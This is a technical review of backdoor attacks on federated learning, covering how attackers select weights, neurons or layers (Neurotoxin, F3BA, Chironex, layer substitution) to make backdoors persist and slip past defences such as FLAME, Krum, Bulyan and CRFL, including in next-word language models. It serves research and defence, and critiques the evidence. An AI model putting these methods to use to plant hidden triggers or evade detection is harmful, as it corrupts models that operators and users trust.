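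This calculation assumes that honest clients' gradients at A stay the same, but the backdoor changes what A does, so their data may begin to produce a larger gradient there. Shi and colleagues therefore train the selected weights to have little effect on the loss for random noise, hoping that other clients' data won't affect those weights either. They also strengthen the selected connections that are most active when a trigger is present. In a test 20 rounds after the attack, the noise method raised the success rate by 22% and the strengthening method by 31%, and each lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%.

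The noise method optimistically assumes that random noise can stand in for photographs of eyes or faces, which look nothing like it. Shi and colleagues suggest that inferring the other clients' data from changes in the global model would be better, but they consider this very difficult.

### Four tasks and four platforms

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on detecting eye disease and recognising faces, with 10 clients each, on predicting loan status, with 51, and on detecting malicious comments, with 100. Ten clients took part in each round. The face and loan data were non-IID, and all the face pictures of any one person belonged to a single client.

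Each trial used 100 inputs of one class that the model classified correctly, with no pattern stamped on them. The attack aimed to make the model assign them to another class chosen at random. The experiments seem to have measured success on the same inputs that the malicious client trained on. If so, the model may have memorised particular examples, which is easier than learning a trigger that works on any new picture.

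Using about 10% of the weights gave a success rate above 90% on the eye and face tasks. With a somewhat larger share, still under 20%, the rate was above 88% on all four tasks after ten further rounds. Too small a share worked less well, with 4% of the weights giving 84% success on the eye task in the attack round. With the same strict cut-off, the backdoor's success rate on the face task faded to 43%.

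The main benefit was a smaller drop in clean accuracy. In the loan task, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points in the attack round, compared with 21.3 points when the attacker changed the whole model. In the face task, it fell by 21.4 points instead of 46.2. Any server that tests its model would still detect a drop that large. The malicious client had pictures of only some of the people, and its model did badly on pictures of the others.

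The 21.3-point figure is meant to represent the earlier model-replacement attack, but Shi and colleagues got it by running their own method on all the weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy in their image experiments with model replacement. How much accuracy selection preserves therefore depends on the task, the data and the timing of the attack, and the benefit may be much smaller elsewhere.

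The team then ran the loan attack on four federated learning platforms, TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL, and its success rate was above 93% on each. On FATE and PaddleFL, the client runs its own training, so an attacker can change the procedure directly. On TensorFlow Federated and PySyft, the server directs the client's training step by step, but an attacker who controls the client's computer can still replace the finished model before the client returns it. The attack added less than 30 seconds, while the platforms typically wait about two minutes for a client.

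These tests show that none of the four platforms checked whether a returned model came from the training the server requested. They didn't measure how well the attack would work in a deployed system with many more clients, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not work well with millions of them. Even in a simulation with handwritten characters, an attacker needed 10% of the clients for a high success rate when the server limited the size of updates, though 1% was enough without that limit.

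When the server took the median of the clients' changes to each weight, the attack's success rate was only 34%. Suppose three honest clients change a redundant weight by −0.01, 0 and 0.01, and the attacker changes it by 0.5. The median is 0.005, so almost none of the malicious change remains. This is a weakness of the selection rule, because honest clients agree closely on the weights it selects, and a large change stands out more there than it would elsewhere. The attackers raised the success rate to 85% by penalising large changes to the selected weights.

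Krum stopped a single enlarged update, but an attacker who sent ordinary-sized updates over many rounds reached 94%. FoolsGold is designed to detect clients that send similar updates, so it was unlikely to catch one attacker working alone.

### Finding backdoor neurons in order to restrain them

An attacker can also search for backdoor neurons in order to avoid relying on them. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack, called Chironex, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*. Its trigger is a faint picture that the attacker blends into an image's frequencies, the patterns of coarse and fine variation that make up the image. Qiao and colleagues argue that backdoor training acts as a shortcut that relies mostly on a few neurons, and that the large changes to those neurons help a server recognise the update.

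The malicious client first trains a trial model with a backdoor. It then works backwards from the output to find the neurons that contributed most to each answer. In the upper layers, a neuron with activation $a$, connected by weight $w$ to a neuron with activation $A$, counts as important if

$$|w\,a| > \gamma\,|A|$$

for some chosen fraction $\gamma$. If $A$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is one tenth, any neuron that contributes more than 1 counts. In the lower layers, the method simply takes the most active neurons.

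The client counts how often each neuron is important for triggered pictures in the trial model, and for clean pictures in the current global model. Suppose a neuron is important for 90 of 100 triggered pictures but only 10 of 100 clean ones. The difference of 80 marks it as a backdoor neuron. The client then trains the model that it will return, using the loss

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trigger}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{backdoor neurons}} (|w| + |b|) + \beta\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{honest}} \rVert$$

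The third term pushes the weights and constants of the backdoor neurons towards zero, so other neurons have to perform part of their function. The last term keeps the whole model close to $\theta_{\text{honest}}$, the model the client gets by training only on its clean data.

Qiao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with similar data, ten of them malicious, and had the server pick ten clients in each of 200 rounds. Against FLAME, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, with a clean accuracy of 90.65%. FLAME accepted about 80% of malicious updates on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and nearly 60% on CIFAR-10, four to eight times higher than for the other attacks. These acceptance rates are rough because a run contains only about 20 malicious updates. FLAME also wrongly rejected about 40% of honest updates, compared with under 10% for the other attacks, which suggests that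 it had trouble telling malicious updates from honest ones.

On Fashion-MNIST against FLAME, the attack's success rate was almost 100% with both penalties, about 20% without the penalty on backdoor neurons, and zero without the penalty that kept the malicious model close to the honest model. Qiao and colleagues designed the attack to avoid detection and left persistence as an open problem. With only one malicious client, the attack's success rate was below 50% against the defences.

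### What the scores measure

The scores answer different questions and require different information:

| Score | What the attacker needs | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | One copy of the model | Strong connections that cancel out |
| Contribution (weight times activation) | The model and example inputs | Connections that could carry a backdoor but don't yet |
| Gradient | The model, with clean and triggered inputs | The effect of a large change |
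| Change over recent rounds | Several successive global models | Whether the trigger affects the weight at all |

Connection strength is the crudest of these measures. A neuron with incoming weights of 3 and −3 has a score of 6, but a trigger that raises both inputs by the same amount won't change its activation. The score also doesn't depend on the target class, which the Trojaning attack uses only when the attacker retrains the upper layers.

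A connection can score low on contribution but high on gradient. If a neuron has an activation of 8 and its connection to the next neuron has a weight of zero, the connection contributes 0 × 8 = 0, so Chironex would not select it. But raising that weight by 0.1 would add 0.8 to the next neuron's input, so the gradient may be large and the connection may score well for sensitivity. The difference fits the purposes of the two attacks, since Shi and colleagues want a place to build a backdoor and Qiao and colleagues want to find one that already exists.

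Redundancy and sensitivity also overlap. In one setting, Shi and colleagues kept the best 30% of weights on each score. If the scores were independent, about 9% of the weights would have made both selections, but on the eye task 15% did. This is probably because a weight with little effect on clean inputs gets a small gradient in honest training, so it changes little and its sensitivity score is reduced less.

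### Do the selected neurons cause the backdoor?

A neuron can respond to the trigger without much influencing the model's prediction. To show that the selected neurons matter, researchers could switch them off in the finished global model and check whether the attack fails while clean accuracy stays high. They would also need to switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers for comparison. None of the experiments above included this test, though several are relevant to the question.

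The Trojaning experiments suggest that a backdoor can work without the selected neuron. A trigger fitted to a randomly chosen neuron had no effect on that neuron, yet the attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered faces from outside the original dataset. The signal must have reached the target class through other neurons. Liu and colleagues also started with an arbitrary logo, found the neurons that responded to it and strengthened their links to the output. This attack succeeded 64% of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 65%. They concluded that many neurons respond to such a trigger but none has a strong causal effect.

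Chironex provides similar evidence. Its backdoor still worked when a training penalty pushed the supposed backdoor neurons towards zero, so other neurons could carry it. The original neurons may well have caused the wrong answers in the trial model, but the backdoor didn't permanently depend on them. Qiao and colleagues did not apply the same penalty to randomly chosen neurons, so some of the added stealth could have come from shrinking weights in general.

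Defences that remove or alter suspicious neurons offer more direct evidence. *FLAIN* (2024) relies on earlier findings that backdoor neurons stay dormant on clean data. When Shi and colleagues removed the least active neurons from their own backdoored models, the attack that used selected weights weakened sooner than the one that used the whole model. We would expect this if the backdoor were in little-used parts of the network, although clean accuracy also fell.

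Careful selection seems to matter more for how long the backdoor lasts than for whether the attacker can plant it. When Shi and colleagues planted the backdoor in randomly chosen weights on the eye task, the attack also had a high success rate at first, but it faded faster. The weights they selected cause the backdoor in the malicious client's model in the sense that restoring their earlier values would undo the attack. But this would be true of any weights the client chose, because it trains normally before changing them and freezes everything else afterwards. The team did not test the two scores separately, so choosing weights that rarely change might have been enough.

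## Why do attackers alter weights that honest training barely changes?

A backdoor fades after the malicious clients leave because honest clients keep changing the weights that carry it. Some attackers therefore try to put the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. The best-known method, Neurotoxin, often made backdoors last at least twice as long in its original experiments, but an adapted version brought no benefit in a November 2026 check. Another attack, F3BA, both selects weights and fits a trigger, and more of its measured gain came from the trigger than from the choice of weights.

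### How honest training erases a backdoor

Honest clients usually have no triggered examples, so they don't set out to remove a backdoor. They erase it by accident, because the weights that carry it also affect ordinary inputs. Take a single weight, and let $w^*$ be the value that best suits the honest clients' data. Near that value, their loss is roughly

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(w - w^*)^2$$

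where $h$ measures how much the weight matters to them. Each round of honest training moves the weight back by some fraction $c$ of its distance from $w^*$, and $c$ grows with $h$. If the attacker has moved the weight from $w^*$ by an amount $d$, the change that remains after $r$ honest rounds is

$$d\,(1-c)^r$$

With $c = 0.05$, half of the change disappears within 14 rounds. With $c = 0.005$, this takes 139 rounds.

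The server can make backdoors take hold and fade faster or slower by applying more or less of the combined update in each round. In the *BackFed* benchmark, backdoors with a fixed trigger took hold sooner but also faded sooner when the server applied more of the update. When it applied only a tenth, they took longer to plant and lasted longer. *BackFed* recommends applying 40% to 60% as a compromise.

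The attack's schedule also affects how well the backdoor survives honest training. In the main ResNet-18 test by Lian and colleagues, four attackers with the whole trigger took part whenever the server picked them over 200 rounds. Their success rate then fell from 87.0% to 53.2% in 100 honest rounds. When they instead took part in every one of 20 consecutive rounds, it fell from 92.0% to 32.0%, although the expected number of malicious updates was the same. One possible reason is that honest training during a long attack erases the changes most exposed to it, so the backdoor comes to depend on the others.

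### Neurotoxin's mask

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neurotoxin* that a small number of weights account for most of the size of the combined update from honest clients, so their attack avoids those weights. The malicious client compares the last two global models and marks the few per cent of weights that changed most in either direction. It then trains on poisoned data but sets the gradient of every marked weight to zero, so those weights don't change.

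Here is the method with six weights, two of them masked:

| Weight | Last global change | Backdoor training, no mask | Backdoor training, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the honest clients make the same changes again in the next round, and we ignore the dilution from averaging, they undo 0.70 of the 0.90 that the attacker put into weights 1 and 4 without the mask. In the other four weights, they undo only 0.05 of 0.65. But the mask also removes more than half of the backdoor's total change, because it stops the attacker from changing weights 1 and 4.

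Masks used in practice are much smaller, usually 1% to 5% of the weights. Neurotoxin therefore avoids only the weights that change most and can alter all the others, including many that may still change a fair amount. Shi and colleagues' search for redundant neurons was far more selective.

A small recent change also doesn't necessarily mean that a weight is unimportant. In the simple model above, honest training barely moves a weight if $h$ is small or if the weight has already reached $w^*$. In the second case, honest clients will start pushing the weight back as soon as the attacker moves it. This is a particular problem late in training, when many weights have settled.

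### How much longer the backdoors lasted

In most experiments, ten clients took part in each round, and one was malicious during the attack. The server limited the size of every update. Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its success rate took to fall below 50% after the attack ended.

The main task in the Neurotoxin experiments was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with backdoors that completed phrases about people or places with insults. After 40 attack rounds, the three backdoors lasted 11, 17 and 18 rounds with ordinary training, and 67, 70 and 54 rounds with Neurotoxin. A longer attack could reduce this advantage. After 100 attack rounds, the third backdoor lasted 159 rounds with ordinary training and 173 with Neurotoxin, although the first still lasted 235 rounds instead of 55.

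The size of the mask mattered as well. These are the lifespans after 80 attack rounds:

| Backdoor phrases | No mask | 1% masked | 5% masked | 15% masked | 45% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About nationalities | 44 | 131 | 197 | 132 | 6 |
| About skin colour | 78 | 120 | 123 | 22 | 1 |
| About roads | 124 | 302 | 235 | 51 | 16 |

A small mask made all three backdoors last longer, but masking 15% of the weights made two of them fade sooner than with no mask. Zhang and colleagues attribute the faster fading to the difficulty of training a backdoor without those weights. An attacker therefore can't keep extending a backdoor's life by avoiding more of the weights that honest clients use.

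The backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 279 on CIFAR-10, and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100. In both tests, the attacker added no trigger and only relabelled ordinary pictures of one class as another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the long lifespans on CIFAR-100 to each honest client having fewer pictures that contradict the backdoor, which fits the earlier results with rare inputs.

Neurotoxin added little when the ordinary attack already worked well, as it did with GPT-2 (a larger language model) and with a set of film reviews. It helped most with backdoors that honest training would otherwise have erased quickly. For example, a backdoor activated by a single common word lasted 122 rounds instead of 32.

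Zhang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the finished backdoors were to further changes. If random noise with variance $s^2$ disturbs every weight, the backdoor's loss rises on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace of the Hessian, adds up the loss's curvature over all the weights. On CIFAR-10 the trace was 2,331 for the ordinary backdoor and 668 for Neurotoxin's, so the same noise would do less than a third as much damage. But honest updates aren't random noise, and the team made this comparison on only two tasks.

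Random noise added by the server shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor more than that of an ordinary backdoor. In one Reddit test, Neurotoxin's fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13. Noise disturbs every weight equally, so choosing weights that honest training barely changes gives no protection against it. Even with the noise, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one.

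According to *BackFed*, the original evaluation of Neurotoxin used the same dataset to train and to test the backdoor, so some of the persistence may come from memorised examples. This applies to the ordinary attack too, so memorisation doesn't explain the gap between the two attacks, but both lifespans might be shorter on new inputs.

### Later tests of Neurotoxin

*BackFed* found that Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. It attributes this to clients with different data computing different masks, so that together they alter more weights, including some that honest clients use. That would make sense if each client computed its mask from its own data. But Neurotoxin's published algorithm bases the mask on the last global change, which would make it the same for every attacker in a round.

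Neurotoxin also needs enough malicious updates to plant a backdoor. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten picked at random per round. A single attacker, whom the server would pick about five times, had a success rate of 0.76% without any defence, while ten attackers reached 63.5%. With a longer attack, Qin and colleagues got results similar to Neurotoxin's original ones. They don't report an ordinary attack with a fixed trigger under the same conditions, so we can't tell from these figures whether the mask helped.

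Neurotoxin also faded in Wang and colleagues' persistence test, but the backdoor that outlasted it had a fitted trigger, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of weights either.

In a check by Lian and colleagues, a single attacker used the same fixed trigger with and without a mask on 5% of the weights, in paired runs without a defence. The first two columns of figures show the masked attack's success rate minus the plain attack's, in percentage points. The last two, calculated from the reported averages, show the share of the initial success rate that remained after 100 honest rounds.

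| Dataset and network | Difference when attack ended | Difference 100 rounds later | Share kept, plain | Share kept, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | −0.1 | −0.1 | 94% | 94% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | −9.4 | −4.2 | 44% | 44% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | −1.1 | −0.8 | 97% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | −6.8 | −4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −8.3 | −3.8 | 33% | 31% |
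| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −7.3 | −4.8 | 51% | 48% |

The masked attack never did better on average, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse with all five seeds. The last two columns show that the mask made the backdoor weaker to begin with, and that what remained faded at about the same rate as an ordinary backdoor.

Lian and colleagues warn that their version may be weaker than the tuned original. Their version estimates the honest changes from the previous global update instead of from clean data, although the published algorithm does this too. A more serious difference is that their attack was shorter. The server picked the attacker about 20 times in 200 rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave theirs at least 40 rounds and expected little improvement from shorter attacks. Lian and colleagues also didn't tune the malicious client's local training for the mask. Their check shows that adding a mask to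 an attack doesn't reliably make it last, but it doesn't refute the original results.

### F3BA changes the signs of weights

Neurotoxin limits which weights the attacker can change, but training determines their new values. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) presents F3BA (focused flip federated backdoor attack), which edits the chosen weights directly. The attack has four parts: choosing weights, changing their signs, fitting the trigger and training the model.

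The malicious client first gives every weight a score, adapted from a method for removing unneeded weights from a network:

$$S = (w_t - w_{t-1})\, w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight's value in the current global model and $w_{t-1}$ is its value in the previous one. A weight moving away from zero gets a positive score and counts as important to the main task, while one moving towards zero gets a negative score. The client selects the lowest-scoring 1% of weights in each convolutional layer and 0.1% in each fully connected layer.

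| Weight | Previous value | Current value | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.0800 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0800 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.0005 |
| D | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.0400 |

Weight A has the lowest score, but it is large and has changed as much as any of the others. Fang and Chen acknowledge that their score tends to pick weights with large values or large changes. So by default, F3BA does not target weights that honest training barely changes, and Neurotoxin's mask might exclude the weights that F3BA selects. A second version of the score ignores the sign and would pick C, which is small and has barely changed.

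In the next part, the client changes signs so that the selected weights respond to the trigger. If the trigger changes a neuron's inputs by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$, the neuron's total input changes by

$$\sum_i w_i\, \delta_i$$

For weights of a given size, this sum is largest when each weight has the same sign as its $\delta_i$. The client therefore sets each selected weight to

$$w_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\, |w_i|$$

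Suppose a trigger changes three of a neuron's inputs by 1, −1 and 1, and the weights on those inputs are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The neuron's total input changes by 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.3. If the attacker reverses the signs of the second and third weights, the total changes by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9. In a real layer, the attacker can alter only about one weight in a hundred, so the effect on each neuron is smaller.

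The client works upwards from the first layer. At each later layer, it runs a few images through the network with and without the trigger to see how the activations from the layer below differ, then matches the signs of the weights to those differences.

While working on the first layer, the client also fits the trigger. It adjusts the trigger's pixels in ten steps to increase the difference they make to that layer's activations, and updates the signs after each step. The target class is used only in the final training, on clean and triggered images, which connects the network's strong response with that class. This training also makes the update look less unusual after the abrupt sign changes.

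Fang and Chen expect the sign changes to last because the selected weights matter little to the main task. That is less obvious for a weight like A. Its sign change takes it from 0.80 to −0.80, which is the direction honest training was already moving it, but far past zero. Honest training might have brought it only to 0.70, in which case honest clients will push it back up. Fang and Chen report no test in which the malicious clients leave, so we don't know how long the backdoor would last without them.

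### How much comes from the trigger

Fang and Chen added the parts of the attack one at a time, with a server that used CRFL, a defence that limits the size of the global model's weights and adds noise to them. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Parts of the attack | CIFAR-10, 50 rounds | CIFAR-10, 100 rounds | Tiny ImageNet, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 87.0 | 84.5 | 50.8 |
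| Training and sign changes | 88.9 | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| Training, sign changes and fitted trigger | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the sign changes added 20.6 points and the fitted trigger added another 27.4. On CIFAR-10, the sign changes added only one or two points, while the trigger added 10 to 13. The trigger accounts for a little over half of the total gain on Tiny ImageNet and more than 80% on CIFAR-10.

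Even this division is uncertain, because Fang and Chen always added the trigger last. No run combines a fitted trigger with ordinary training, so the trigger might reach 98% without the sign changes, or it might work so well only because the signs already match it.

The score's contribution is even harder to judge, because the 20.6 points come from both choosing weights by score and changing their signs. The experiment doesn't test changing the signs of randomly chosen weights. That might work just as well, since any weight responds more strongly to the trigger once its sign matches. Or it might damage the model, in which case the score would be essential.

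The F3BA paper also includes no test of its fitted trigger on a model trained only by honest clients. This can matter because, in *BackFed*'s tests, optimised triggers such as IBA's reached success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. F3BA's trigger might have less effect on its own because it isn't optimised for a particular class.

### F3BA against defences

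In their main tests, Fang and Chen compared F3BA with Neurotoxin and the original distributed attack, with four of 20 clients malicious and the server picking clients at random. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks got past three defences that try to repair the global model by retraining or pruning it. On Tiny ImageNet, F3BA kept working under these defences, while the two older attacks soon faded. On that dataset, F3BA also overcame three defences that filter or adjust clients' updates, while the older attacks failed against them. But only F3BA had a fitted trigger, so its lead isn't good evidence for its choice of weights.

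Bulyan, which discards outlying updates and then averages the values nearest the median for each weight, was one of the strongest defences. F3BA needed the second version of its score to get past it, along with a stronger penalty for straying from the global model. With 20 clients, Bulyan can allow for at most four malicious ones. Fang and Chen kept this assumption fixed and varied the true number:

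| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10, 50 rounds | CIFAR-10, 100 rounds | Tiny ImageNet, 50 rounds | Tiny ImageNet, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 37.2% | 61.2% | 39.8% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |

With two malicious clients, the attack failed on CIFAR-10, where a 10% success rate is about chance. With four, it often succeeded, even though Bulyan's assumption still held. The drop in success rate from 37.2% to 16.7% when two more attackers joined suggests that individual figures are noisy. More attackers also reduced clean accuracy, which after 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 was 66.3% with two and 56.8% with eight.

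When CRFL added a low level of noise, F3BA's success rate was close to 100%, while the two older attacks failed on Tiny ImageNet. Adding enough noise to defeat F3BA in most rounds reduced the global model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging.

The SparseFed defence seems well suited to stopping attackers who alter weights that honest training barely changes, because it applies only the largest changes in the combined update. It weakened Neurotoxin but didn't stop it. F3BA reached an attack success rate of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on Tiny ImageNet after 100 rounds. Fang and Chen suggest that F3BA's changes are not necessarily small, which fits the default score's bias towards large weights.

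F3BA was slower when malicious clients were rarer. With plain averaging, four attackers among 100 clients, and 40 clients picked per round, it took 100 rounds to reach 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The distributed attack reached 24.4% and 30.1%, respectively.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the value of a selection rule, researchers need to compare it with a random choice of the same number of weights in the same layers:

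$$\text{selection effect} = S(\text{selected weights}) - S(\text{random weights})$$

Here $S$ is the success rate after a fixed number of honest rounds. Shi and colleagues came closest to this when they planted a backdoor in random weights and saw it fade faster, but they combined two scores. For Neurotoxin, the control would be a mask over a random 5% of the weights. If the random mask also weakened the backdoor at first, researchers could separate the harm of training fewer weights from the benefit of avoiding those that honest training changes most.

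Both attacks in such a comparison should have:

- the same trigger, malicious clients, attack rounds and poisoned examples
- the same limit on the size of updates
- equal effort spent on tuning, since an attack with fewer available weights may need longer local training
- test inputs that the malicious clients did not train on
- several paired runs

Researchers should also stop each attack at a similar success rate, or at least report what share of the initial rate remains. Otherwise a backdoor that starts at 99% will usually have a longer lifespan than one that starts at 60%, even if both fade equally fast.

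F3BA would need eight versions, one for each combination of selected or random weights, changed or unchanged signs, and a fixed or fitted trigger. When the signs stay unchanged, the malicious client would have to train only the chosen weights, because otherwise the choice of weights would make no difference. The fitted triggers should all come from the same model so that they share one pattern.

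## Why do some attacks change only the upper layers?

The attacks above choose individual weights, but an attacker can also choose whole layers and poison only those. Some attacks choose the upper layers because these turn features into classes, so changing a few of them should be enough to link a trigger to the target class. In image classifiers, a few layers often carry most of the backdoor, and attacks that alter only those layers get past defences that stop ordinary poisoning. But the layers that matter aren't always near the output, and they vary with the network and the trigger.

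### What an upper layer can do on its own

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, start from the usual picture of an image classifier, in which lower layers detect edges and textures and upper layers combine them into objects. A trigger is also made of edges and colours, so the lower layers may already respond to it. The attacker then only has to change what the upper layers do with that response. (The Trojaning attack of 2018 relied on the same idea when it retrained only the layers above the chosen neuron.)

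Suppose a neuron just below the last layer has an activation of 0 for clean pictures and 2 for pictures with a yellow square. If the attacker raises the weight from this neuron to the target class from 0 to 3, the target class's score rises by 2 × 3 = 6 for triggered pictures and doesn't change for clean ones. But if the neuron's activation were 2 for clean pictures too, their score would also rise by 6. The argument for changing only the upper layers therefore depends on the lower layers already responding differently to the trigger.

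### Finding the layers by swapping them

Zhuang and colleagues find the important layers with a method they call Layer Substitution Analysis. The malicious client does all of it on its own data:

1. Train the global model on clean data to get an honest copy, then train that copy further on poisoned data to get a backdoored one.
2. Replace one layer of the backdoored copy with the same layer from the honest copy, and measure the attack success rate on triggered pictures kept out of training. Put the layer back and repeat this for every other layer.
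3. Rank the layers by how much success each replacement cost.
4. Start again from the honest copy and insert backdoored layers in that order, until the success rate reaches a set share of the backdoored copy's rate, normally 95%.

If $S$ is the success rate, the score of layer $l$ in the third step is

$$\Delta_l = S(\text{backdoored copy}) - S(\text{backdoored copy with honest layer } l)$$

The layers inserted by the end are the backdoor-critical layers. Here is an example with a backdoored copy that succeeds 95% of the time:

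| Layer | Success with the honest version of this layer | Success lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 5 |
| 3 | 40% | 55 |
| 4 | 92% | 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 75 |

The client first inserts layer 5 into the honest copy, which raises its success rate to, say, 30%. Adding layer 3 raises it to 91%. This exceeds the required 90.25% (0.95 × 95%), so the client stops, and layers 5 and 3 are the critical layers.

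In a real five-layer network, Zhuang and colleagues found that the first fully connected layer was the only one whose replacement disabled the backdoor, and that inserting this layer alone into the honest copy made the backdoor work. The result is less striking than it seems, because this layer holds about 98% of the network's weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper. There is also another fully connected layer above it.

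Testing layers one at a time can miss important layers when either of two could carry the backdoor alone. Replacing just one would leave the backdoor working, so both would score near zero. The client would then insert less useful layers first and might alter more of the model than it needed to.

### Poisoning only the critical layers

The attack built on this analysis backdoors only the critical layers and uses honestly trained versions of the rest. Changing a few layers adds little to a distance measured over the whole model. The malicious clients also estimate the models that honest clients will send and keep their own close to them.

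Zhuang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server picked ten clients in each of 200 rounds, always including one malicious client, and the trigger was a small square in the corner of the picture. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and non-IID data, MultiKrum and FLAME each accepted 93% of malicious updates when the attacker poisoned only some layers. When the attacker poisoned the whole model, MultiKrum accepted 3% and FLAME 6%.

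On VGG19, with similar data on every client, MultiKrum accepted 99.5% of malicious updates but only 33.3% of honest ones. It kept just four updates per round, and the malicious clients built most of their model by averaging several honest models. Such an average is probably nearer the centre of all the updates than a typical honest update is.

The most informative experiment is a control in which the attackers poisoned the same number of non-critical layers, chosen at random. These are the attack success rates under FLAME, in per cent, with similar data on every client:

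| Network | Critical layers | Same number of other layers | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| ResNet18 | 89.9 | 46.5 | 3.3 |

Poisoning the whole model failed because FLAME rejected most of the updates. On VGG19, FLAME accepted 98.5% of the updates that poisoned the wrong layers, but these carried almost none of the backdoor. The attack therefore had to change few enough layers to get its updates accepted, while including the layers needed to implant the backdoor. On ResNet18, poisoning randomly chosen layers still gave a 46.5% backdoor success rate, so the backdoor is less confined to particular layers there.

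Most experiments on neuron selection lack a control of this kind, but this control fixes only the number of layers, not the number of weights. Zhuang and colleagues count 62 layers in ResNet18 because they treat a layer's weights and its constants as separate layers, and none of the constants turned out to be critical. If the random choice drew on all 62, it would often have picked layers with very few values. Part of the gap might then come from how many values the attackers changed rather than which layers they changed.

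The choice of layers seems to affect the attack's success more than the steps that keep the malicious model close to benign ones. On ResNet18 with non-IID data, removing those steps lowered the malicious acceptance rate from 93.0% to 51.8%, but the attack success rate only from 90.7% to 87.6%. The server apparently doesn't have to accept every malicious update for the backdoor to work.

When the server used plain averaging, layer selection had a mixed effect. With non-IID data, it raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 83.6% on VGG19 and from 70.5% to 89.1% on ResNet18, but lowered the rate from 99.9% to 78.8% on the five-layer network. Under FLTrust, which weights updates instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, the layer attack had a slightly lower average success rate than ordinary poisoning on both large networks, but the difference means little because those averages varied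 by about 30 points between runs.

The attack still worked when 2% of the clients were malicious, with one malicious update every five rounds, but failed at 1%. It also failed under MultiKrum when the clients' data were very uneven, although the model had hardly learned its main task in those runs either.

### How critical are the critical layers?

The attack didn't need every layer identified as critical. Its success rate stayed high when Zhuang and colleagues removed 60% of the critical layers at random, and when they added many non-critical ones.

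This may explain why a defence that examined each layer separately did poorly. Zhuang and colleagues applied MultiKrum to one layer at a time, so that the other layers could not obscure a large change in one. The last layer of ResNet18 stood out, but the critical convolutional layers did not, and the server kept accepting them. The attack still succeeded 87.3% of the time on ResNet18 and 94.8% on VGG19 when clients held similar data. When their data differed (non-IID), it succeeded 52.4% and 64.3% of the time, respectively.

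The set of critical layers also changes during training. The malicious clients normally repeated the analysis in every round. When they instead reused the layers found in the first round, the success rate on ResNet18 with plain averaging was only 37.9%. In the first round, the global model has learned very little, so its layers may not yet have the roles they play later.

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, found that repeating the analysis less often weakened the attack only slightly under FLAME. The two results are compatible because an attacker who repeats the analysis every few rounds can correct an early mistake, which is impossible if the analysis is never repeated.

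### Adjusting the transplanted layers

Foroughi and colleagues point out that moving a backdoored layer into an honest copy of the model can damage both the backdoor and the main task. The layer was trained to work with the layers around it in the backdoored copy. In the honest copy, it receives different activations from the layers below and passes its output to layers with different weights above.

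The Layer Smoothing Attack finds the critical layers in the same way and inserts them into the honest copy. It then freezes all the other layers and trains the inserted ones a little more on poisoned data so that they adapt to the layers around them.

With ResNet18 and FLAME, the new attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 82.1% for Zhuang and colleagues' attack in the same paper. Its malicious acceptance rate was also higher, at 89.5% compared with 57.0%. On VGG19, the acceptance rate rose from 65.5% to 97.0%, but the success rate rose only from 92.5% to 93.0%. On the five-layer network, the acceptance rate more than doubled, but the success rate again barely changed.

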